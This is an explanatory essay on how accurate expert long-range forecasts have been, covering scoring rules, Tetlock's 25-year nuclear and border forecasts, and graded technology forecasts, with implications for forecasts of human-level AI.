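# The accuracy of expert long-range forecasts, and what it implies for AI timelines

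## What a long-range forecast is and how its accuracy is measured

A long-range forecast is a forecast about something ten or more years ahead. Governments, companies and funders constantly rely on such forecasts, often without writing them down. A city that builds a school, or a ministry that orders a new weapon, makes assumptions about the world in which people will use it. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer asked 82 people, about half of them at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, what the next fifty years would bring. They justified the study by arguing that planners would guess about the future anyway, so the guesses might as well be systematic and come from people who know the subject.

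People often have to act on a long-range forecast well before they can check it. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe a 1997 question about how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 or 100 years. An attack would settle the question at once. If there is no attack, the 100-year forecast can't be scored until 2097, when hardly anyone who made one will be alive. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, would prefer planners to ask which actions today suit their long-term interests instead of what the future will bring. Planners would then rely less on forecasts, but they would still have to decide which futures to take seriously.

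An AI timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, usually given as a median year with a range around it. "Human-level AI" is a general label for AI that matches people across most tasks. People already use these timelines to choose careers and allocate research money, before anyone can know which forecasts are right. The next best evidence is how accurate experts were on older questions whose outcomes are now known.

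### Scoring a probability

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A question is settled when we know its outcome and can score the answers. For that, the date must have passed and the question must have been clear. Tetlock and colleagues check clarity with a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. Some of their own questions failed. For example, it is unclear what exactly makes a country a formally declared nuclear power.

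The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

(f − x)²

The score for each question is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question always gives a score of 0.25.

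The error is squared so that forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 90% likely. If she says 90%, her expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging to 80% would raise it to 0.10. In general, a person who believes p and states f has an expected score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

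Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The choice between the two rules matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe happens after one forecaster gave it a 10% chance and another gave it 1%. Their Brier scores are similar, at 0.81 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 4.6. A forecaster who said 0% would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Tetlock and colleagues mainly use the Brier score but recommend the logarithmic score for discouraging forecasters from missing cataclysms.

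An average score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Of all the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. The most common calibration failure is overconfidence, which means stating ranges too narrow, or probabilities too extreme, for how often one is right. In *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Brown (1973) had people spread their probabilities over the possible answers and scored them once the facts were known. The true answers tended to fall in the tails, where people had put little probability, and Brown noted that other experiments had found the same.

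### Why the baseline is the real test

Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose that 12 of 100 countries will see their borders change over the next 25 years. Anna gives every country a 12% chance. She is perfectly calibrated and her Brier score is about 0.106, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which borders are more likely to change. Ben gives 20 countries that look unstable a 50% chance each, and 10 of them change. He gives the other 80 a 2.5% chance each, and 2 of them change. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, but his score is about 0.070, and all of the improvement comes from discrimination. Carl gives every country a 0% chance. He is right about 88 of them, but his score of 0.12 is the worst of the three.

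All three easily beat the 0.25 that a person scores by always saying 50%, so beating that score means very little when the event is rare. Forecasters should instead be compared with a baseline, a simple rule such as Carl's "nothing changes", Anna's base rate, or "the trend continues". Anna's rule is a harsh standard because she had to know in advance that 12 borders would move, which nobody does. Tetlock and colleagues make the same point about the base rates in their own study, saying that a forecaster who beats a rule built with hindsight has done something nontrivial.

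In a textbook case from weather forecasting, John Finley, a US Army sergeant, began in 1884 to forecast twice a day whether there would be tornadoes in each of eighteen regions. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from CAWCR, an Australian weather-research centre, lists 2,803 forecasts, of which 96.6% were right. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

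The criticism is a little unfair to Finley. His critic missed the value of the forecasts by counting right answers, just as Finley had missed their weakness. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times, and 28 of those came. He gave the all-clear 2,703 times and was wrong in 23. A tornado therefore followed 28% of his warnings and less than 1% of his all-clears, so his forecasts did separate higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones. If he had stated those two percentages instead of yes or no, his Brier score would have been about 0.015, better than the 0.018 for always stating the base rate. Both figures use hindsight, since he couldn't have known his own hit rate that spring.

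### Risks that build up over the years

Many long-range questions ask whether something will happen at any time before a date, and here intuition does badly. If an event has a probability p of happening each year, and the years are independent, then the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

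1 − (1 − p)^T

If an event has a 1% chance of occurring each year, the chance that it occurs at least once in a century is about 63.4%, because the chance that it never occurs is 0.99^100, or about 36.6%.

People often make one of two mistakes when they convert a 1% yearly risk of disaster into a risk over a century. Some add the yearly risks, get 100%, and conclude that disaster is certain, though one more year would bring the sum to an impossible 101%. Others average them and get 1%, which treats a century as no more dangerous than a single year. Adding is nearly right over short periods, because the risk over ten years at 1% a year is 9.6% and the sum is 10%. The error grows over longer periods. If someone gives an event a 20% chance over five years, the same assumptions imply 36% over ten years and 67% over twenty-five, while adding would give 40% and 100%.

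The formula can also be used in reverse to check an AI timeline. If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance of human-level AI within 25 years works out to about 2.7% a year, which implies roughly 24% within ten years. A forecaster who says 50% for 25 years but only 5% for ten may reasonably believe that the yearly chance will rise as the technology improves. She then has to multiply together a different 1 − p for each year, and she should be able to defend the additional assumption that the chance will rise.

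### Why old forecasts teach so little

The obvious way to apply the scoring rules is to collect old long-range forecasts and score them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried this for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how much to trust its own predictions. He looked for large retrospective studies, considered grading some old forecasts himself, and commissioned a new study from researchers who had done one before. He learned very little, and he spends most of the article explaining why.

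Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One forecast from Gordon and Helmer's panels was that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, but said that precise wording would have read like a legal contract and discouraged people from answering.

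Even a precise forecast can be impossible to score, because suitable records may be missing. A 1967 forecast predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers checking it found two sources, but these disagreed substantially, and one counted people from the age of 15.

How to judge a forecast also depends on how sure the forecaster was. In 1977 someone predicted that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. Muehlhauser lists this among the forecasts clear enough to judge, but the prediction as he presents it includes no probability, and a miss counts more against a forecaster who was 90% sure than against one who was 50% sure. Gordon and Helmer did better than most on this point, since they asked several panels for the years by which an event was 50% likely and 90% likely.

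An accurate forecast can be just as hard to interpret. In 1980, world population was forecast to grow by 55% between 1975 and 2000, to 6.35 billion. To know whether that took any insight, we would need to compare it with a simple extrapolation of the existing trend, and exercises of this kind rarely include that comparison.

Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to try hard. Most exercises had no plan for checking the forecasts, and as far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent ones ever checked them later. Gordon and Helmer, whose panels wrongly expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984, could suggest no reward for their panellists except mental stimulation, and it is hard to see what the panellists stood to lose by being wrong.

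Finally, even when one method seems to do better than another, the study's design seldom shows why. Gordon and Helmer questioned their panels four times. Between rounds they reported the group's answers, asked dissenters for reasons and reworded some questions, while some panel members dropped out and others joined. The median date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 over three rounds. Any of the changes between rounds could have caused this shift, and Gordon and Helmer could only guess at the reason. Only a randomised experiment, or something close to one, would separate the effects of those changes.

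Muehlhauser also worries that a grantmaker's hurried, loosely worded forecasts may not resemble those in any study. He concludes that we mostly can't tell from the surviving evidence whether long-range forecasts are good or bad. He also found that Tetlock's forecasting tournaments came closest to avoiding these faults, although hardly any of their long-range results were available in 2019.

### Far off, loosely defined, or happening only once

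A long horizon is the most obvious obstacle to testing a forecast, and also the easiest to overcome. In 1972 someone forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Scientists measure this well-defined quantity, so testing the forecast only required waiting. Sometimes the wait is shorter than the forecast's horizon. Gordon and Helmer's panels thought world population might be around 8 billion by 2100, but Bauman, looking back from 2020 in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, could already put it at 7.8 billion.

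Waiting doesn't settle whether a loosely defined outcome has happened. Gordon and Helmer's panels also forecast "reliable weather forecasts", with a median date of 1975, and people could argue indefinitely about whether those exist yet. One remedy is to name judges in advance. Muehlhauser describes a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether there would be "fairly convincing evidence" for a supposed new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people were to decide, with three physicists available in case they disagreed. This can work, but it takes a lot of work, and the forecaster has to predict how the judges will decide as well as what the physics will show.

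Forecasts of one-time events are also hard to score. Finley made 2,803 forecasts, so his 28% describes his track record. But if someone gives a one-time event a 28% chance, either outcome is compatible with the forecast. The best anyone can do is score the same person on many other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

Forecasts of human-level AI have all of these problems. Many timelines put it a decade or more away. The definition leaves open which people the AI has to match, on what share of tasks and at what cost, and the forecast date depends on the answers. Gordon and Helmer had this problem in 1964. They first asked their automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". They changed the question to when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150, and the median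 answer was 1995. When they explained that "comprehend" meant only being able to respond to printed questions, the median moved to 1990, which could have happened without anyone on the panel changing their mind about computers.

There is no base rate for the arrival of human-level AI, because it has never happened before. The term is also vague, so the year a forecaster names may pass while people still dispute whether human-level AI has arrived. Much of the evidence about AI timelines therefore has to come from how well experts have forecast other subjects. Tetlock and colleagues published one of the longest carefully scored records, on expert forecasts about nuclear weapons and national borders, 25 years after some of the forecasts were made.

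## Political forecasts scored after as long as 25 years

The nuclear and border forecasts began as a sideline in a larger project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 1984, Americans were arguing bitterly about where the Soviet Union was heading. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that liberals feared President Reagan would push the Soviet leadership back towards Stalinism, while conservatives insisted that the Soviet system would never change. Then Gorbachev took power and began reforms that ended with the country falling apart. Hardly anyone had expected this, but liberals and conservatives both soon claimed that it had proved them right, so Tetlock decided to collect experts' forecasts and score them once the outcomes were known.

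Tetlock published the main results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Tschoegl and Armstrong report in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007) that he recruited 284 people whose jobs included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and had collected 82,361 forecasts by 2003. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as, in an example from Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, a country's GDP growing by less than 1.75%, by more than 3.25%, or by something in between. The experts divided ten points among the three outcomes. They answered for countries inside and outside their speciality, so Tetlock could compare specialists with highly educated outsiders. He also compared both groups with simple rules, such as giving every outcome equal odds, predicting the base rate, or assuming that recent trends would continue.

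Specialists barely did better than the outsiders, and neither group did well against the simple rules. When Tetlock described the project to Daniel Kahneman in 1988, Kahneman joked that the average expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the *New York Times*. Tetlock says the data showed more or less this. The experts were also badly overconfident. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

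Forecasts in *Expert Political Judgment* were less accurate the further ahead they reached. Tetlock had asked about horizons of up to 25 years, but by 2005 only a few of the 10-year forecasts had come due and none of the 25-year ones had. He told Muehlhauser that "long-term" in the book usually means three to five years. Muehlhauser checked the scores and found that accuracy had moved towards chance by less than he had assumed, though people sometimes cite the book as evidence that expert accuracy declines to chance within five years.

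### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock also found that the better forecasters differed from the rest in how they reasoned. Their politics made little difference, and people on the left and right did about equally well. He described two styles of reasoning with labels borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with a single favourite theory, which might be about free markets, socialism or environmental collapse. Foxes combine several theories and accept that these sometimes conflict.

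Tetlock gives the example of a television producer who asks experts whether Saudi Arabia will have a fundamentalist coup. The hedgehog has a gripping story about why one is coming. The fox lists some sources of instability and some powerful forces holding the country together, and says the status quo will probably continue. The producer books the hedgehog, even though foxes' forecasts are usually better.

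The blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists scores from the book on a scale where higher is better. Foxes scored 0.015, random guessing −0.01 and hedgehogs −0.025. A cautious extrapolation of recent trends scored 0.035, and formal statistical models 0.07. Foxes therefore did better than chance but worse than the extrapolation, which needs no knowledge of politics. However, Tetlock got more foxes than hedgehogs to give probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

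Tschoegl and Armstrong argue that hedgehogs are still worth consulting. When Tschoegl worked as an economist in Tokyo, his fund-manager clients talked to several forecasters to learn the range of plausible outcomes as well as the most likely one. Hedgehogs are good at showing that range. Their errors also partly cancel out, since their average forecast was close to the foxes' average. Trusting a single hedgehog is therefore much riskier than averaging an optimistic one with a pessimistic one.

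### The dart-throwing chimpanzee

Tetlock and colleagues have since written that the book found specialists struggling to beat outsiders and base rates. They say it didn't show that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts at the possible answers, although that is the popular summary. They also say it didn't show that forecasting is futile beyond three or five years, and that it had no direct data on that question.

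Cato Unbound, an online journal, described the average expert as only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly worse than simple extrapolation. (It counted about 28,000 predictions, probably because it treated the three probabilities on each question as one prediction.) The popular version is easy to understand, since people retelling this result can turn "only slightly better" into "no better", and the hedgehogs as a group did do worse than random guessing.

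The chimpanzee comparison also makes the experts look worse than they were. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, relays the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and the possible answers fixed in advance. A chimpanzee choosing among three sensible ranges of GDP growth can't pick a million per cent, so the answer choices give it some of the experts' knowledge. Berkeley undergraduates, who represented uninformed people in Tetlock's book, did very badly on the same questions. Collins considers extrapolation a fairer baseline, and the experts did poorly against that too. That result is more damaging to the experts, and correcting the chimpanzee comparison doesn't change it.

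### A tournament with short deadlines

The book interested American intelligence agencies, and between 2011 and 2015 their research arm, IARPA, ran a forecasting tournament with five competing teams and a control group. A typical question, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They looked for people who were good at spotting patterns and willing to test their own beliefs. They trained these people, had them work in groups, and used algorithms to combine their forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. The most accurate forecasters became known as superforecasters.

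The project showed that some people are reliably better than others at forecasting over short horizons. Questions generally concerned events more than a month and less than a year away, and Muehlhauser reports that most forecasts had horizons of one to six months. People now ask superforecasters about AI decades ahead because of this record, which rarely extends beyond a year.

At the tournament's longest horizons, about 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as chance, while superforecasters did much better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly beyond a year. One of his readers objected that some questions asked whether an event would happen by a certain date. As that date approaches, forecasters already know what happened in part of the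 period, so their answers improve even if they are no better at predicting next month than next year. The measured change in accuracy therefore depends partly on how the organisers worded the questions, and the data cover horizons far shorter than 25 years.

### The forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The long-range questions from Tetlock's original project could not all be scored until 2022. He had asked such questions only sporadically, alongside the main work, because few people involved expected anyone to show skill 25 years ahead. He and his colleagues scored two sets. In the first, forecasters estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. In the second, they estimated how likely a country's borders were to change, through secession or through a deal or war with a neighbour. For every case, they gave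 a probability for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

Thirteen people answered the nuclear questions in 1988. Four of them were specialists, meaning they had spent a good portion of their careers on nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997, 34 people answered both the nuclear and the border questions. Eleven counted as nuclear specialists and 9 as border specialists, based on how they rated their own expertise. Tetlock had asked them to choose the top ratings only if they had written articles or other analysis on the subject. The rest were highly educated generalists with a professional interest in world politics. Most people spent about an hour on the nuclear questions, or roughly three minutes per country.

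Of the 42 nuclear questions over the two years, 5 ended in a declared bomb within 25 years, a base rate of 12%. Of the 40 border questions, 9 (23%) ended in a change, including Sudan's loss of its south and Russia's seizure of land from Ukraine. Averaged over all three horizons, the nuclear specialists had a Brier score of 0.034 and the generalists 0.057 (lower is better). On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference that chance could easily produce.

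| Question and horizon | Specialists | Generalists | Always predict the base rate | Always predict no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

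Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was half that of a rule given the true base rate in advance. On borders, both groups' error was only 0.02 lower than the rule's. Error grew about 2.5 times faster on borders, by roughly 0.005 a year compared with 0.002 for nuclear weapons.

Specialists and generalists were both well calibrated on nuclear proliferation. Nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from discrimination, meaning that they were better at telling future nuclear powers from other countries. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measures discrimination by the area under the curve. This is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives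 1. The nuclear specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from about 0.86 to about 0.75.

When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. This matters because a forecaster could catch every new nuclear power by predicting that every country would become one. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists might overpredict in this way, since their work seems more important if nuclear weapons are spreading.

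### Why expertise helped with bombs but not borders

The average 25-year forecasts for individual countries make the specialists' advantage easier to understand.

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Declared and tested a bomb in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
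| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

The generalists knew which five countries to worry about, but gave all five a probability close to 50%. The specialists could at least partly tell them apart, rating the three that went on to test bombs above 70% and worrying less about Iraq, though they were still wrong about Iran.

One forecaster said in 1997 that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces deterred them. The forecaster saw South Asia and North Korea as exceptions, where nationalism would outweigh any sanctions. The forecaster thought India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and they did so the next year. The forecaster put North Korea "5 to 10 years away", and it tested its first bomb after nine. The forecaster found the Middle East harder to predict, because several countries there had the means to build a bomb but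 Israel and the United States were watching them. Based on the pattern of forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues think this reasoning was widely shared among the specialists but not the generalists.

They suggest that a few questions might reproduce most of it: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it thinks its survival is at stake, whether allies could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or aid could make it stop. A country is a serious risk if the answers to the first two are yes and the answers to the last two are no.

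It is hard to write a similar list for borders. In another commentary on the study, the political scientist Daniel Treisman argues that expertise helps most when events follow regular causes that outsiders can't easily see. If the causes are obvious, everyone gets the answer right, and if they differ from case to case, nobody does. The causes of border changes tend to differ from case to case. Someone who has spent years studying Quebec may know little that helps with Ethiopia and Eritrea, but the study would have counted that person as a border specialist for both.

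Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, puts more weight on technical knowledge. Newspaper readers can follow a border dispute reasonably well, but they tend to underestimate how hard it is to build a nuclear bomb. Etel Solingen, who studies nuclear proliferation, suspects instead that the generalists relied on a popular theory that states with dangerous neighbours eventually want their own bomb. As her explanation predicts, the generalists gave higher probabilities than the specialists to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. But the same theory should also have led them to give Pakistan a higher probability, and they gave it 51% while the specialists gave it 71%. A lack of detailed knowledge could explain both errors.

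All of these explanations came after the results, and the study's two subjects are too few to distinguish between them. If the border specialists had won, someone could have argued just as plausibly that local knowledge matters more in ethnic politics than in physics.

### If history had gone differently

A forecaster who gave Iran a 52% chance of getting the bomb loses points because Iran didn't get it, even though it might have. Tetlock et al. asked colleagues which "what if" scenarios since 1997 were at least moderately plausible, and the only one was a nuclear-armed Iran. Tetlock et al. then rescored the forecasts as if Iran had got the bomb between 2008 and 2022. The specialists' advantage grew from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, because they had given Iran a slightly higher chance of getting the bomb than the generalists had.

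Tetlock and colleagues also tried a more drastic version in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya followed Iran in acquiring nuclear weapons. Everyone's scores got much worse, and the specialists' lead shrank to 0.36 but did not disappear. Their later reply is more pessimistic, saying that the lead would vanish quickly if a nuclear Iran set off a chain reaction through the Arab world and beyond. Their figures support that only for a chain reaction larger than the one they tested. For forecasts about borders, they imagined Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan breaking away, and still found no significant gap between specialists and generalists.

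The ranking is much more fragile on nuclear war. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years, and 11% within 25. The generalists gave 13% and 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. A single attack before 2007 would have reversed the order, giving the specialists 0.85 and the generalists a better score of 0.73, so this comparison is very weak evidence of skill. The two groups also nearly agreed on the risk over 100 years, at 40% and 42%, so trusting the specialists more would hardly change that estimate.

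### What so few forecasters can show

At most 47 people took part, and only 15 of the entries came from nuclear specialists. There were even fewer independent outcomes. The five positive nuclear cases come from three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each count twice, once for 1988 and once for 1997. The main statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate observations, but a country that hasn't tested a bomb within 25 years can't have tested one within five or ten. The evidence for the specialists' lead is therefore weaker than the p-values suggest, although the specialists' average was about 20 points higher than the generalists' for each of the three countries with positive cases.

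Forecasters gave probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the instructions told them to answer 0 if they thought the truth was closer to 0 than to 0.1. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. A forecaster who thought Sweden had a 4% chance and another who thought it had a one-in-a-million chance would both have answered 0, so the study can't show whether anyone could distinguish small risks from tiny ones. This rounding matters little for the Brier score, but Tetlock and colleagues had to replace each zero with 0.01 to avoid infinite logarithmic scores.

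Tetlock and colleagues also chose questions that forecasters had a chance of answering correctly. They wanted events that were neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain, and limited themselves to slow-moving subjects where less than 25% of cases would change in 25 years. Asking who will be president 25 years from now would reveal little, since everyone would fail. A reader of Muehlhauser's article who had spent years trading in prediction markets pointed out more generally that the future looks perfectly predictable if the question is whether the Sun will exist in ten years, and hopeless if the question is how a coin will land in ten years. An average accuracy figure for "the future" therefore mostly reflects which questions were chosen.

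Poast objects to the questions for a different reason. He argues that a good theory of politics predicts what will happen under certain conditions, and a question about whether something will happen by 2022 leaves the conditions out. His example is the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale war, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate even though it appears to have failed. That is too generous, because nobody can tell whether a forecast was right if its condition was never met. Poast does have a point that conditional forecasts are useful, because a government that can influence the outcome needs to know what would change the odds.

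### Sceptics and meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues designed the study around a dispute between two schools of thought. Those they call radical sceptics think long-range political forecasting is hopeless, because tiny accidents can change the course of history and nobody can measure the world well enough to spot the ones that matter. They attribute an expert's correct forecast about something 25 years away to luck. They make an exception for obvious forecasts, such as the absence of war in Scandinavia in the 1990s. Collins (2016), in *Why prediction is pointless*, says he largely held the sceptics' view before reading Tetlock's book and still partly does.

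Moderate meliorists agree that forecasting gets harder the further ahead one looks, but they expect some outcomes to remain predictable. Some political systems counteract disturbances, as when sanctions and alliances keep a country from building nuclear weapons. An expert who understands those pressures may be able to forecast accurately many years ahead, though how many depends on the subject, the period and the forecaster.

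Meliorists can now point to the nuclear specialists, who beat both generalists and the base rate at 25 years. Before this study, the evidence for skill at that range was anecdotal. Sceptics can reply that expertise added nothing on the border questions, and that Tetlock and his colleagues chose the subjects themselves. They can also argue that the nuclear specialists merely followed the news, and that their lead came from easy countries such as Sweden and Brazil, which any attentive reader could have ruled out.

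The last argument doesn't hold up well. Tetlock and colleagues found that the specialists still beat the generalists on various lists of hard cases. One list contained only countries that did get the bomb, and it proves little, because whichever group gave higher probabilities was bound to score better on it. The wider lists are more convincing. On just the five countries that the generalists put near 50%, two of which never got the bomb, the specialists' average forecasts score about 0.13 and the generalists' about 0.23, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The specialists clearly knew something about the hard cases. It is still an open question whether specialists in other subjects know anything comparable, and the sceptics have a much stronger case there.

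Tetlock and colleagues also extended the results beyond 25 years by fitting a curve to the scores. On this curve, border forecasts become no better than always saying 50% just after the 50-year mark, while nuclear specialists still beat that standard after a century. Their formula makes the expected Brier score at time t equal to

1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

where α and β are positive numbers chosen to fit the data. As t grows, the score rises towards 1, which means being completely certain and always wrong. A forecaster who has lost all foresight can still say 50% and score 0.25, so the curve can't be right at very long horizons. It also rests on scores at only three horizons, from a period without a nuclear war.

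The dispute is hard to settle because both schools can explain away almost any result. Sceptics can call a success a fluke, and meliorists can blame a failure on hurried forecasters or an immature science. Tetlock and colleagues want the two schools to design studies together and bet on the results in advance. For forecasts beyond five years, a sceptic might expect specialists to have an advantage of 0 standard deviations, give or take 0.1, while a meliorist might expect 0.2, give or take 0.15. The nuclear specialists' advantage of 0.4 would miss the sceptic's prediction by four times the sceptic's margin, but the meliorist's by only 1.3 times the meliorist's margin, so another result like it should change the sceptic's view a lot. Each side would also nominate questions that it expected the other to get wrong, which would answer some of the complaints about hand-picked subjects. Tetlock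 and colleagues have proposed a follow-up tournament with a deadline of 2049.

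## Old technology forecasts graded in hindsight

Engineers, novelists and government panels have been publishing technology forecasts for decades, so researchers can grade old ones without waiting until 2049. A researcher collects predictions that came with a date, decides what each one meant, checks whether it came true, and calculates the hit rate, which is the share that came true. Most of the old predictions don't include probabilities, so researchers can't compute Brier scores for them.

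Graders who agree on the facts can still score a forecast differently because it is hard to decide what the forecast meant. Gordon and Helmer's panels predicted in 1964 that by 1984 soldiers would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". Mullins (2018) points out in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* that the bazooka, which dates from 1942, fits this description. One grader could call the forecast a hit, since armies did have such weapons in 1984. Another could call it a miss by 42 years. A third could reason that experts in 1964 knew about bazookas and must have meant something else, and then either guess what it was or exclude the forecast.

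Graders also have to decide how much error to allow. The 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was wrong as written, since the level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. For a 28-year forecast, that allows an error of just over eight years, so this one would count as a success.

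### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-point scale, from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (the grader wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking). About 45 of the 100 averaged 2 or better, the standard for calling a forecast accurate.

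The experts gave their best grades to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers with many uses. They gave their worst to human hibernation (listed twice, once for days and once for months or years), nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and inexpensive missile defence. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He attributes this to the fact that computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

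An observation by the economist John Kay seems to conflict with this. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) argues that someone who projected past progress forward from 1966, as the Hudson Institute did, would have expected far too much in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living, and too little only in electronics. So the field with the best hit rate was also the one where following the trend led people to underestimate progress.

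These findings are compatible because Kahn and Wiener mostly predicted that things would exist by 2000, and such predictions are correct even if the things arrive early. If a field moves faster than expected, nearly everything on the list arrives in time. Part of the 80% may therefore reflect how fast computing moved rather than how well anyone foresaw the details.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), who accepted Albright's grades in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks this means they expected 90 or more of the hundred to come true. He points to a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means chances between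 17% and 83%, so anything on the main list should have been above 83%.

A softer reading is that they gave most of the innovations a 65% to 90% chance, in which case they were still overconfident, though less wildly. They do say in the book that they aren't trying to predict particular aspects of the future, which is their best defence. Muehlhauser takes this disclaimer to cover the book's broad scenarios, not the list. That seems fair, since it is hard to read a list of "very likely" innovations as anything but predictions.

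### Hundreds of forecasts at once

A single book may be unusually good or bad, so other researchers have pooled forecasts from many documents. In 2013, Fye and colleagues, including Mullins, published a grading of technology forecasts that began as a project for the US Defense Department. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that Fye and colleagues used the same 30% rule. Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38 or 39% of the time, and forecasts of 11 years or more only 14%. Fye and colleagues excluded horizons beyond 20 years as outliers. Mullins had already expanded the work in 2012, and reports that across both studies, long-range technology forecasts were less accurate than shorter ones, and forecasts based on quantitative data were more accurate than the rest.

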